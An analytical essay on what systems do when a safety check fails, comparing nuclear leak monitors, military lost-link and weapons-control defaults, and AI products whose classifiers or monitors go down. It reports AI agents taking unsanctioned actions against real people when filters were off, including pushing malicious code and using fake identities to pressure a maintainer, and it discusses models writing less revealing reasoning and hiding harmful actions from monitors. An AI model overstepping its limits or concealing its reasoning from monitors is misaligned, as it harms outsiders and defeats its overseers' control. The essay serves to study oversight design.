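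Duke Energy's *Licensee Event Report 269/2011-04, Revision 1* (2013) found that this had gone on for more than three years at all three reactors. A similar problem had come up in 2006, but the plant hadn't fully fixed it. Changing the alarm setting solved the problem at steady full power, but not at lower power or during start-up. Duke Energy, like Entergy, considered the danger minimal because operators had other ways to spot a leak.

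At Oconee, an improvement in the reactor made its monitor less useful, and something similar may be happening with AI models. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended monitoring models' written reasoning, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, reports that Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's fuller documentation calls the decrease "substantial".

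The decline seems to have continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra does worse than GPT-6 Astra on chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. One possible cause is a design change, described in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, that lets models think longer before writing each piece of their reasoning. If the chain of thought reveals less, two monitors that both read it would lose information at the same time.

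OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra is better behaved than its predecessor. Its evidence includes tests of whether Astra respects security limits and stays within its instructions, and a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The fall in flags is encouraging, but a monitor that detects half as much misbehaviour would also raise half as many flags, so a developer can't interpret the fall without separately checking how much the monitor would catch.

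### How large a fall counts as an outage

OpenAI's overview doesn't specify a level of monitorability below which the company would restrict the model. Nuclear rules do set such levels. Waterford's switches could still detect a leak of 4.4 gallons a minute, but they counted as out of action because they were required to detect a leak of one gallon a minute.

An AI company can derive a minimum from the expected-loss argument. Running the system is worthwhile only while h(1 − d)L, the hourly harm that gets past the monitor, is less than the hourly benefit b. The lowest acceptable detection rate is therefore

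d = 1 − b/(hL).

In the earlier example, the system earned $200 an hour and would have caused $1,000 an hour of harm without monitoring, so the monitor must stop at least 80 per cent of harmful events for the company to break even. If the detection rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent, twice as much harm gets through and the net benefit falls to zero. At 75 per cent the company loses $50 an hour, even though the monitor still stops three-quarters of harmful events. The company should then apply its operating default as if the monitor were down, or at least withdraw the permissions that depended on it.

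The company also has to allow for error in its own measurements. If a monitor catches 85 of 100 known harmful actions, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 78 per cent, which is below the 80 per cent minimum. If it catches 340 of 400, the measured rate is the same, but the plausible lower limit rises to about 82 per cent. Applying the default whenever the lower limit is below 80 per cent is cautious, and gives the company a good reason to run larger tests.

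Concealment is harder to allow for. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of ordinary harmful actions but only 30 per cent of those a model tries to hide. The overall detection rate falls below 80 per cent once the model hides more than one in six of its harmful actions. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that share, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's chief scientist called it "very valid" to worry that models could come to disable or completely evade monitors (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). It therefore seems wise to judge the monitor by its lower detection rate for irreversible actions. The higher rate may be adequate for small mistakes that are easy to repair.

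Outsiders can help test whether a monitor still works. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months. Among other things, the team will assess whether the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is close to a proof test by people who didn't build the monitor, though a new model could make the result out of date as quickly as cleaner water did at Oconee.

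## Military defaults when communications or identification are lost

An armed force can't always wait to test or repair a failed instrument. During a battle, the enemy may disable its radio links or its means of telling friend from foe. Either firing or holding fire can then lead to the deaths of people the force is supposed to protect.

### What the US directive requires

Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on weapons that can act without an operator. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, as a homing missile does when a pilot has aimed it at a particular ship.

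The 2012 text set an explicit default for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as armed drones. "In the event of degraded or lost communications", these weapons were not allowed to choose and attack targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected. They could still attack targets selected before the link failed.

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no such clause. It does have a general rule for weapons that can't stay within their limits. That rule also dates from 2012, but the wording has changed.

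| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | A timeframe that fits the commander's and operator's intentions | A timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't stay within them | "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input" | "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" |
| What testing and training must achieve | "ensure" that weapons behave this way | "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
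| Lost communications | No new targets for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No specific clause |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" makes the rule slightly stricter. A weapon that signals its operator over a dead link has sought input but hasn't obtained it, so under the 2023 wording it clearly has to stop. The removal of the word "human" matters less because the new text defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Paul Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, regards the geographic limit as a real addition because it rules out autonomous weapons unbounded in time and space. He also notes that "sufficient confidence" is a softer requirement than "ensure".

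The general rule doesn't fully replace the deleted clause. By itself, it wouldn't stop a drone that has lost its link from choosing a new target while still within its permitted time and area. Instead, the 2023 directive relies on approval in advance. A semi-autonomous weapon can skip senior review only if it has no mode in which its designers intend it to act autonomously. A drone built to start choosing targets when jammed has such a mode, so three senior officials must approve it before development and three again before fielding. Some defensive and non-lethal weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

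The 2012 clause was never an absolute ban either, since a weapon that fell outside it could go to a similar review, so deleting it changed less in practice than it might seem. Designers no longer have a plain instruction to settle what a weapon does when its link fails. They still have to guard against failures in general, and the directive still lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes. But according to a sentence added in 2023, minimising failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

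Another change makes a lost link more serious. The directive lets some autonomous weapons skip senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend a base or vessel against a sudden attack by objects such as missiles or aircraft. Scharre explains that under the old text, people had to be in the same place as the weapon and could shut it down by hand, but the new text drops this condition. A distant supervisor who loses the link also loses the ability to shut the weapon down. The definition of a supervised weapon requires that operators be able to intervene even after a failure, so a weapon that can't be stopped any other way arguably doesn't qualify as supervised. It would be better if the directive said this explicitly.

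The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon must also review the directive every year, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. No new text appears to have become public by the start of December 2026, so the 2023 version is the latest one available to the public.

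Other signs suggest that the Pentagon expects to rely less on an operator's link. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 that envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions. A defence bill approved by a Senate committee in June stresses human judgement but also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

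The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but a team that hasn't decided whether to monitor its system can't have decided what to do if monitoring fails.

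### Who may fire when a unit loses contact

Air defence units work under a simpler scheme. In US doctrine, a commander gives each unit one of three weapons control statuses.

| Status | Aircraft the unit may shoot at | Aircraft it can't identify |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Any that it hasn't identified as friendly | May shoot |
| Weapons tight | Only those it has identified as hostile | Must not shoot |
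| Weapons hold | None, except in self-defence or on a formal order | Must not shoot |

A unit that can't identify an aircraft may fire on it under weapons free but not under weapons tight. The rules of engagement and the right of self-defence apply under every weapons control status.

The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms has defined "autonomous operation" as the mode an air defence unit enters after losing all communications with higher command. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for controlling its weapons and engaging hostile targets. The definition doesn't prescribe a weapons control status (free, tight or hold), so that has to come from standing orders or the last order the unit received.

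That last order may be out of date. Suppose headquarters sets weapons free because no friendly aircraft are due for the next hour, and the unit's radio fails twenty minutes later. If friendly aircraft return two hours after that, a unit still following the old order may shoot them down. A safer order would carry an expiry time, after which the unit reverts to weapons tight unless it hears otherwise.

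### What a drone does when its link fails

An uncrewed aircraft also needs a default for flying, since it can't simply stop. Details vary between aircraft, but a typical lost-link procedure runs as follows:

1. The onboard computer expects regular signals from the control station. If none arrives for a set period, it treats the link as lost.
2. The aircraft holds its course or circles while it tries a backup link. In US airspace, its transponder switches to code 7400, which tells air traffic controllers what has happened.
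3. If the link stays down, the aircraft follows a route that the crew loaded earlier. It often climbs first, because height may restore a direct line to the antenna.
4. It circles at a chosen point while the crew try to reconnect.
5. If they fail, it flies home and lands itself, or, if it can't land without a pilot, goes to a place where it can come down without hurting anyone before the fuel runs out.

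The crew give air traffic controllers the aircraft's planned route so that other aircraft can keep clear while nobody is flying it. They also have to update the route during the mission, because a direct line home that was safe at take-off may cross a mountain two hours later.

The waiting period in the first step keeps the aircraft from abandoning its mission at every brief interruption, but if the period is too long, the aircraft might fly well outside its permitted area before reacting. At 370 km/h, an aircraft covers about 1 kilometre in ten seconds and 31 kilometres in five minutes.

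Weapons on a remotely piloted aircraft such as the Reaper need a command from the crew, so the aircraft can't fire a new shot while the link is down. It can stop firing but has to keep flying, so it has a separate default for each.

The lost-link procedure can itself fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link during a test flight in Maryland and should have returned to base. Instead, it flew about 37 kilometres and entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault. An enemy may also exploit a predictable default. Iran claimed that it captured an American RQ-170 drone in 2011 by jamming its link and then feeding it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran while trying to fly home. US officials disputed this and the truth isn't public, but a return route that depends on satellite navigation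 is a weak fallback against an enemy who can jam both the link and the satellite signals.

### The Tornado that gave no reply

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry's findings in 2004.

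Air defence units identify friendly aircraft partly by identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies. The Tornado's transponder did not reply. The board thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and found that the equipment could fail without warning the crew. The crew probably did not know that IFF could not identify them as friendly. The battery had also not loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes it could have used, which removed another chance of recognising the aircraft.

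The battery also lacked the full picture of air traffic that other units had. Its own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board judged that with the full picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. As the Tornado descended towards its base, it matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The designers had made that profile broad to cover missiles used worldwide, but the board thought it should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The self-defence rules covered any object that threatened the battery itself.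 The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

Neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder can reply to an IFF query, so a missing reply was poor evidence of an enemy when so many of the objects in the sky were friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, and the Iraqi air force flew none. If the transponder had failed on even one coalition sortie in 1,000, about 41 sorties would have given no reply.

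The crew had followed their rules, and their training had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. According to the board, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if they had waited. But waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, so it would be unfair to put all the blame on their decision.

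On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that with so many aircraft and batteries, Patriots had potentially millions of occasions to observe a friendly aircraft. Even an error rate of one in a million is too high with that many encounters.

### Always and never

People who design and control nuclear weapons describe their task as "always/never", meaning that a weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and never otherwise. The two aims conflict when communications fail. A lock that needs a code from headquarters prevents unauthorised use, but also prevents authorised use if headquarters is gone.

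Let p be the probability that firing is the right action, F the harm from firing wrongly, and M the harm from wrongly holding fire. Firing has the lower expected harm when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M).

If wrongly firing is nine times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the probability that firing is right has to exceed 90 per cent, but if the harms are reversed, it only has to exceed 10 per cent. Two forces met with the same silence can therefore sensibly have opposite defaults, either because they face different harms or because silence is stronger evidence for one than for the other.

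From the late 1950s, US nuclear bombers worked under a rule first called "fail safe" and later "positive control". Commanders could send the bombers up on a warning, so that an attack wouldn't destroy them on the ground. Each bomber flew towards a set point outside Soviet territory and turned back there unless it received a coded order to continue, so a bomber whose radio had failed would not attack.

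For these crews, p was low and F was enormous. Most silences would come from false alarms, exercises and faulty equipment, and a mistaken attack could start a nuclear war. The rule also particularly suited bombers, which can turn back after takeoff. A ballistic missile can't turn back, so launching it early gains no time to decide.

A loss of communications can look like an attack, as it did on 24 November 1961. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, lost contact with the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland and with the headquarters for North American air defence at the same moment. The lines were supposed to be independent, so an attack seemed possible, and commanders ordered bomber crews to prepare for take-off. A bomber already flying near Thule then confirmed that the base was intact. An overheated motor at a single relay station in Colorado had cut all the lines. Even if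 the bombers had taken off, they would have turned back by default.

Under positive control, an enemy who destroyed the command system could, in principle, also turn the bombers back. The United States reduced this weakness by making the command system harder to destroy, keeping a flying command post in the air continuously from February 1961 to July 1990.

### When the government may no longer exist

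A British missile submarine spends months hidden at sea, receiving messages without replying. If the United Kingdom had been destroyed, nobody would be left to send a launch order. If the crew were forbidden to fire without a new order, an enemy might be tempted to strike the government first. The crew can physically launch without a code from ashore.

Each British prime minister writes a letter of last resort by hand to the commander of each of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding, from a series of checks, that the government no longer exists. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The prime minister's options reportedly include ordering the commander to retaliate, ordering the commander not to retaliate, leaving the decision to the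 commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

Britain's letters of last resort are an unusual default because their existence is public but their contents are secret. A prime minister can therefore order restraint without weakening deterrence, since an enemy still has to fear retaliation. Someone with political authority also makes the decision calmly and in advance. However, the letter may be years old, and its writer can't have known who would attack or why. The checks a submarine commander uses to judge whether the government has survived are also uncertain, though losing several separate signals over several days is much better evidence of its destruction than one dead radio.

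The Soviet Union went further with a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know comes from interviews with former Soviet officers and designers, including those in David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009). In these accounts, the leadership would activate the system during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and communications with the leadership had failed, launch authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

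Lost communications therefore made an attack by Perimeter more likely and an attack by a US bomber less likely. But silence alone wasn't enough for Perimeter, which also required the earlier activation, the explosions and the officers' decision. The system reportedly looked for signs of an explosion besides seismic ones, such as radiation, which helped because a large earthquake could cut cables and disturb seismic sensors at the same time. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and reportedly rejected it.

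Supporters of Perimeter argued that it made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will remain possible has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. This is a serious argument, but it must be weighed against the chance of an error in the bunker. Retaliation cannot restore a destroyed country, so M is large mainly because the prospect of retaliation may deter the first strike. The Soviet Union lost much of that deterrent benefit by keeping Perimeter secret.

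### An enemy with a jammer

A serious military objection to the conservative default for conventional weapons is that if every drone holds fire when it loses contact, an enemy who can jam the link can disarm the whole force without destroying a single drone. As with the certificate servers, the attacker benefits when the system refuses to act. One jammer may affect many drones at once. The enemy will switch it on just before attacking, when the drones are needed most, and the soldiers they were protecting may die.

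The possible loss of communications is one of the main arguments for autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports a belief that these weapons would let forces operate where communications are degraded or denied and where traditional systems may not work. It also notes that US policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. According to NDTV, the revised targeting doctrine says that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

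The objection shows that a force can't hold fire in every case, but not that a weapon should be free to choose any target once the link is lost. Armed forces use several narrower exceptions, all of which have drawbacks.

The most common exception is self-defence, which applies even under weapons hold, so a jammed unit can still shoot at something that is attacking it. But the exception depends on the unit's ability to recognise an attack. The Patriot crew fired under a self-defence rule at an aircraft that threatened nobody. The exception also does little for a force whose task is to attack, since a drone that may only defend itself won't stop an advancing column of tanks.

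Commanders can also delegate authority before contact is lost. President Eisenhower approved instructions in the late 1950s that allowed certain commanders to use nuclear weapons in an attack if they couldn't reach him in time. This reduced what an enemy could gain by killing the president or cutting his communications, but it also meant that more people could make a fatal mistake, at a time when they knew least about what was happening. A failed telephone line might have been enough to put the decision in a commander's hands. In January 1961, McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a large Soviet action and couldn't reach the president could start a nuclear war.

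The deleted 2012 clause gave drones a more limited exception, letting them finish attacks on targets an operator had already chosen. Jamming would then stop new attacks but not those already under way. The danger is that the operator's choice can become outdated. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h can be almost 17 kilometres away after 20 minutes, and a building that was empty when the operator selected it may have filled with people. This exception is therefore much safer for a missile that arrives in 30 seconds than for a drone that circles for hours.

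The 2023 directive's limits on time and area can contain the damage when a weapon chooses its own targets. A weapon that may attack ships in an empty stretch of sea for 20 minutes is less likely to kill bystanders than one that may search a town all day. But an enemy that discovers the limits can keep its ships outside the area or wait out the 20 minutes.

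## AI products and agents when a safety check stops answering

Even without an attack, an AI product can lose its safety check because the checking program's server is overloaded, its login has expired, or a conversation is too long for it to process. Developers publish what their products do in such cases. The defaults differ widely, partly because some checks screen text and others screen actions.

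### A text filter that fails open

Microsoft sells access to language models through its Azure cloud service. A separate filter uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to screen each request and answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without it. Microsoft stated this rule in November 2025, and its *Content filtering overview* still gave it in April 2026.

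The unfiltered answer arrives with the ordinary status code for success. The only sign of the outage is an error message in a field for filter results, and Microsoft tells customers to check for it. An application that checks only the status code will treat unfiltered text as filtered. Even a careful programmer could miss the error by using the wrong field name, because the 2025 documentation calls the field "content_filter_result" and the 2026 version calls it "content_filter_results".

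This default keeps a fault in the filter from taking down every application that depends on it. It also lets the customer, who knows the audience, decide whether to show an unchecked answer. A homework helper for children can withhold any answer that arrives with the error, while a tool that summarises contracts for lawyers can show it. But withholding works only if the application waits for the whole answer. If it displays the text as the model generates it, a child may have read several paragraphs before the application receives the error.

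Failing open is riskier for an agent because its output may be a command instead of text. Microsoft's newer guardrails can screen an agent's tool calls, though this feature was still in preview in June 2026. Microsoft's overview doesn't cover what happens when this screening is unavailable, so customers would have to test it themselves. It does describe two ways a check can be missing even when nothing has broken. An agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on its underlying model, so a check that exists only in the model's guardrail doesn't protect the agent. Customers can also add some checks to an agent's guardrail that have no effect on agents yet, such as one that tests whether source documents support an answer.

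### Refusing the action and keeping the session going

Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. In its auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews riskier actions before they run. Most file reads and most edits inside the project folder skip this review, so they can continue when the classifier is down. Anthropic's guide to permission modes and its list of error messages, both from November 2026, describe what happens to the other actions.

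| What goes wrong | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Auto mode is unavailable when a session starts | Starts in manual mode, where the user approves most actions |
| Anthropic's server doesn't review the session at all | Sends its own requests to a classifier |
| The server gives no verdict on one action | Refuses the action, and stops work after ten responses in a row without a verdict |
| The conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier request, and the software can't shorten it | Asks the user, or refuses the action if no one is there to ask |
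| The classifier can't review a sub-agent's finished work | Delivers the sub-agent's report with a note to verify the work |

Refusing the action protects the user's files and any system the agent can reach. This causes little disruption when the fault is brief, and Anthropic describes most failed classifier requests as transient. If retries keep failing, the company advises users to continue with read-only tasks and return to the blocked action later.

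Claude Code also doesn't treat every missing verdict as a sign of danger. A separate safety filter sometimes stops the classifier from processing a conversation because of something said earlier. Claude Code then denies the action, but tells the agent that the action hasn't been judged unsafe and instructs it to continue with other tasks. Earlier versions sent the agent the same message as when the classifier had judged an action unsafe. Auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and earlier versions counted the filter's refusals towards those limits.

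The last row of the table is an exception to failing closed. A sub-agent is a helper that does part of the main agent's task. Letting its report through with a note when the final review is unavailable is reasonable, because Claude Code has already put each of the sub-agent's actions through the normal checks and the main agent's later actions will be checked too. The weakness is that the note goes to another language model, which can verify the work only if it has an independent way to do so, such as running the tests itself. Without a note, the main agent might have no sign of a problem. In early versions, when an error stopped a sub-agent, Claude Code passed the text of the error message to the main agent as if it were the sub-agent's result.

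A classifier may also be running normally but lack a fact it needs. Anthropic chose different defaults for different missing facts. If a command would delete a whole folder and the classifier can't determine which folder, it blocks the command until someone names the folder exactly. This protects files that may be impossible to recover, and only one command has to be rewritten. If the classifier can't determine whether a code repository is public, it doesn't block an upload for that reason alone. This leaves some risk of a leak, which Anthropic probably accepted because programmers upload code many times a day and would otherwise be interrupted constantly.

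### Different settings for different deployments

DefenseClaw, a security tool from Cisco, sends an agent's prompts and tool calls to a separate program called a gateway, which decides whether to allow them. It works with Claude Code and with rival agents. Cisco's *Fail modes* (as of May 2026) distinguishes a gateway that can't be reached from one that sends an unusable reply, such as a garbled message or one that contains no decision. By default, DefenseClaw allows the action in both cases and displays a warning. Cisco recommends these settings:

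| Deployment | If the reply is unusable | If the gateway can't be reached |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | Allow | Allow |
| Machine that builds and tests software automatically | Allow | Allow |
| Live service for one customer, best effort | Allow | Allow |
| Live service for one customer, strict | Block | Allow |
| Regulated service shared by several customers | Block | Block |

Cisco reasons that gateway restarts are brief, and that cutting off a programmer's tool during each one would be worse than a short gap in inspection. An unusable reply probably means that somebody has misconfigured the system, and blocking makes the mistake hard to ignore.

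This argument is fairly convincing on a laptop, where the agent's own permission checks can still run when DefenseClaw doesn't. The setting for a strict live service is harder to defend. A garbled reply stops the agent, but the agent keeps running if the gateway is down, so the service has the same weakness as browsers that accepted a certificate whenever they couldn't reach its issuer. A company that chooses this setting should be confident that neither an outsider nor the agent can take the gateway down.

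The regulated service gives up the most availability. Its agent stops work even during a routine restart, and Cisco tells operators to have someone paged immediately when the gateway goes down. This is the only one of the five settings that blocks every uninspected action.

An operator can also be wrong about which default is in force. DefenseClaw's configuration still includes an older setting for each agent, with the legacy value "closed", that has no effect on what the tool does when a check fails. Cisco warns about this, but someone who reads only the configuration file could think the system fails closed when in fact it fails open. It would be safer to switch off the gateway on a test machine and see whether a harmless command still runs.

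### How well a person replaces the classifier

When auto mode is unavailable, Claude Code asks the user to approve commands, so the value of this default depends on how well users spot dangerous ones. In the August 2026 study, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one dangerous command, and Anthropic ran its classifier on the same commands. Anthropic reports the totals below, the 800 commands that only the classifier stopped, and the 6 that only the tester stopped. The other two figures were calculated by subtraction.

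| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, so as the only check it would have let 116 through, or 11 per cent. The testers stopped 143 and would have let 910 through, nearly eight times as many. A company that switched from the classifier to the testers during an outage would therefore stop only about 15 per cent as many dangerous commands as before.

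The testers also added little as a second check behind a working classifier. They refused 6 of the 116 commands it missed. They would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder than average for people too.

Anthropic commissioned the study, and a research vendor recruited the testers, who worked in an environment built for it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The comparison omits the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocked in the same sessions, which is important because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions include a block. This suggests that the classifier is much more selective than one that blocks everything, but it doesn't show how often its blocks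 are right.

Data from real use show the same pattern but have different weaknesses. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

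Users seem to look harder at Claude Code's plans than at its individual actions. They approve 97 per cent of the actions it asks about but reject 39 per cent of its plans. Many of those rejections must be about taste or efficiency, not safety. Still, during an outage it is probably better to ask a person to approve one written plan, and have software enforce it, than to ask for fifty separate approvals. Asking less often wouldn't be enough by itself, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

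Too many approval requests may also lead users to turn off the checks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. If an outage causes a hundred approval requests in a session that would normally have few, more users may choose that mode and stay in it after the classifier recovers.

Human review can still be useful, and Anthropic recommends it for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. An engineer who spends ten minutes reviewing one change to a live database is doing a different job from a tester who clicks through a long session, and the study didn't measure how well the engineer would do.

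### Agents running with their filters switched off

Operators sometimes remove safety filters deliberately. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models on simulated networks. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them open internet access and had the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking, switched off.

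According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions over 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

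AISI reports no matching runs with the classifiers on, so this is evidence of what agents may do without a filter but not of what a filter would have prevented. Other conditions were unusual too. The exercise was hard, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, and AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Other operators also can't use 10 in 122 as a rate, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that it had left behind.

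The delay in detection has a clearer lesson for operating defaults, because with the classifiers off, AISI was relying on general security monitoring that wasn't built to watch agents. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when that monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had accepted open internet access for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

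Switching a filter off for a test is a planned outage. A nuclear plant that takes equipment out for maintenance can arrange compensatory measures beforehand, and AISI is now introducing its own compensatory measures. These include monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run, finer control over which parts of the internet an agent can reach, and a rule that staff must justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

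### Restricting the agent without stopping it

When a check is down, an operator can withdraw just the permissions that depended on it. The simplest restriction is read-only access. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the source until the user approves. Those commands usually go through the classifier, though, so plan mode partly depends on the check that may have failed. For the database agent, a read-only login would be more reliable, because the database itself would refuse any change. The agent should also lose the ability to send messages to outsiders, or it could still leak what it reads.

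Agents that work overnight need a restriction that doesn't wait for an answer. Claude Code has a mode for this, which allows actions that normally need no approval or were approved in advance. It immediately refuses almost everything else, and the agent can continue with its remaining work.

Another option is to queue the agent's changes until the monitor recovers. Suppose the agent proposes 60 changes an hour, the monitor can review 90, and the outage lasts three hours. By then 180 changes are waiting, and new ones keep arriving. If changes arrive at a rate of a per hour, the monitor can review m per hour and the outage lasts T hours, the time needed to clear the queue is

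aT / (m − a) = (60 × 3) / (90 − 60) = 6 hours.

If the monitor could review only 66 changes an hour, clearing the queue would take 30 hours. A company that plans to queue changes therefore needs either a monitor with plenty of spare capacity or a limit on the queue's length.

Queued changes go out of date. An account that had no orders at noon may have one by three o'clock, so the monitor has to check each change against the current database just before it runs. The agent may also plan later steps as though the queued changes had already run. The simplest approach is to queue only changes that don't depend on each other and discard any that have waited too long.

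A third option is to allow only reversible actions. The database agent could hide a suspected duplicate account for 30 days instead of deleting it. In the earlier example, where 1 command in 100 was damaging and a harmless one was worth $50, waiting for the monitor's verdict on a deletion was worth $43.25. If restoring a wrongly hidden account costs $100, hiding accounts unchecked is worth

0.99 × $50 − 0.01 × $100 = $48.50,

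which is better than waiting to delete them. This remains true as long as a mistake costs less than about $625 to repair. The calculation assumes that hiding an account is as useful as deleting it and that somebody notices each mistake within 30 days. A customer who shops once a year might not.

Whether an action is reversible also depends on what it sets off. If hiding an account automatically sends the customer a goodbye email, nobody can take the email back. What Claude Code's classifier allows depends partly on who created the thing at risk. It normally lets the agent delete jobs it started earlier in the session, but blocks it from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

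### Halting an agent in the middle of a task

Any of these restrictions may take effect while an agent is halfway through a task, and rerunning the interrupted step can be harmful. If the connection drops partway through a response from Claude that may already have requested actions, Claude Code doesn't repeat the request, because that could carry out the same actions twice. It keeps the completed parts of the response, runs any actions the agent had finished requesting, and continues from their results.

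A company can make repeated requests safe by giving each change a unique number and having the database ignore any number it has already processed. If the agent asks twice for a $30 refund under number 4417, the customer receives $30 once. The agent can then retry after a lost reply without first finding out whether the first request went through.

Linked changes need a further safeguard because the monitor may fail partway through them. The monitor could review all the changes before the first one runs. Claude Code does something similar when the agent writes a short program to carry out several actions. The classifier reviews the program once, before it starts, and doesn't review the individual actions inside it.

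As with the deleted US rule on drones and preselected targets, an approval given in advance may be out of date by the fifth change, and the monitor won't check the results of the first four. Reviewing the whole set at once therefore suits short sequences that take seconds, preferably ones that the database can undo as a unit. For a task that lasts hours, the company needs planned stopping points where everything is consistent. The default can let the agent continue to the next stopping point if the steps before it are already approved, and otherwise undo its work back to the last one.

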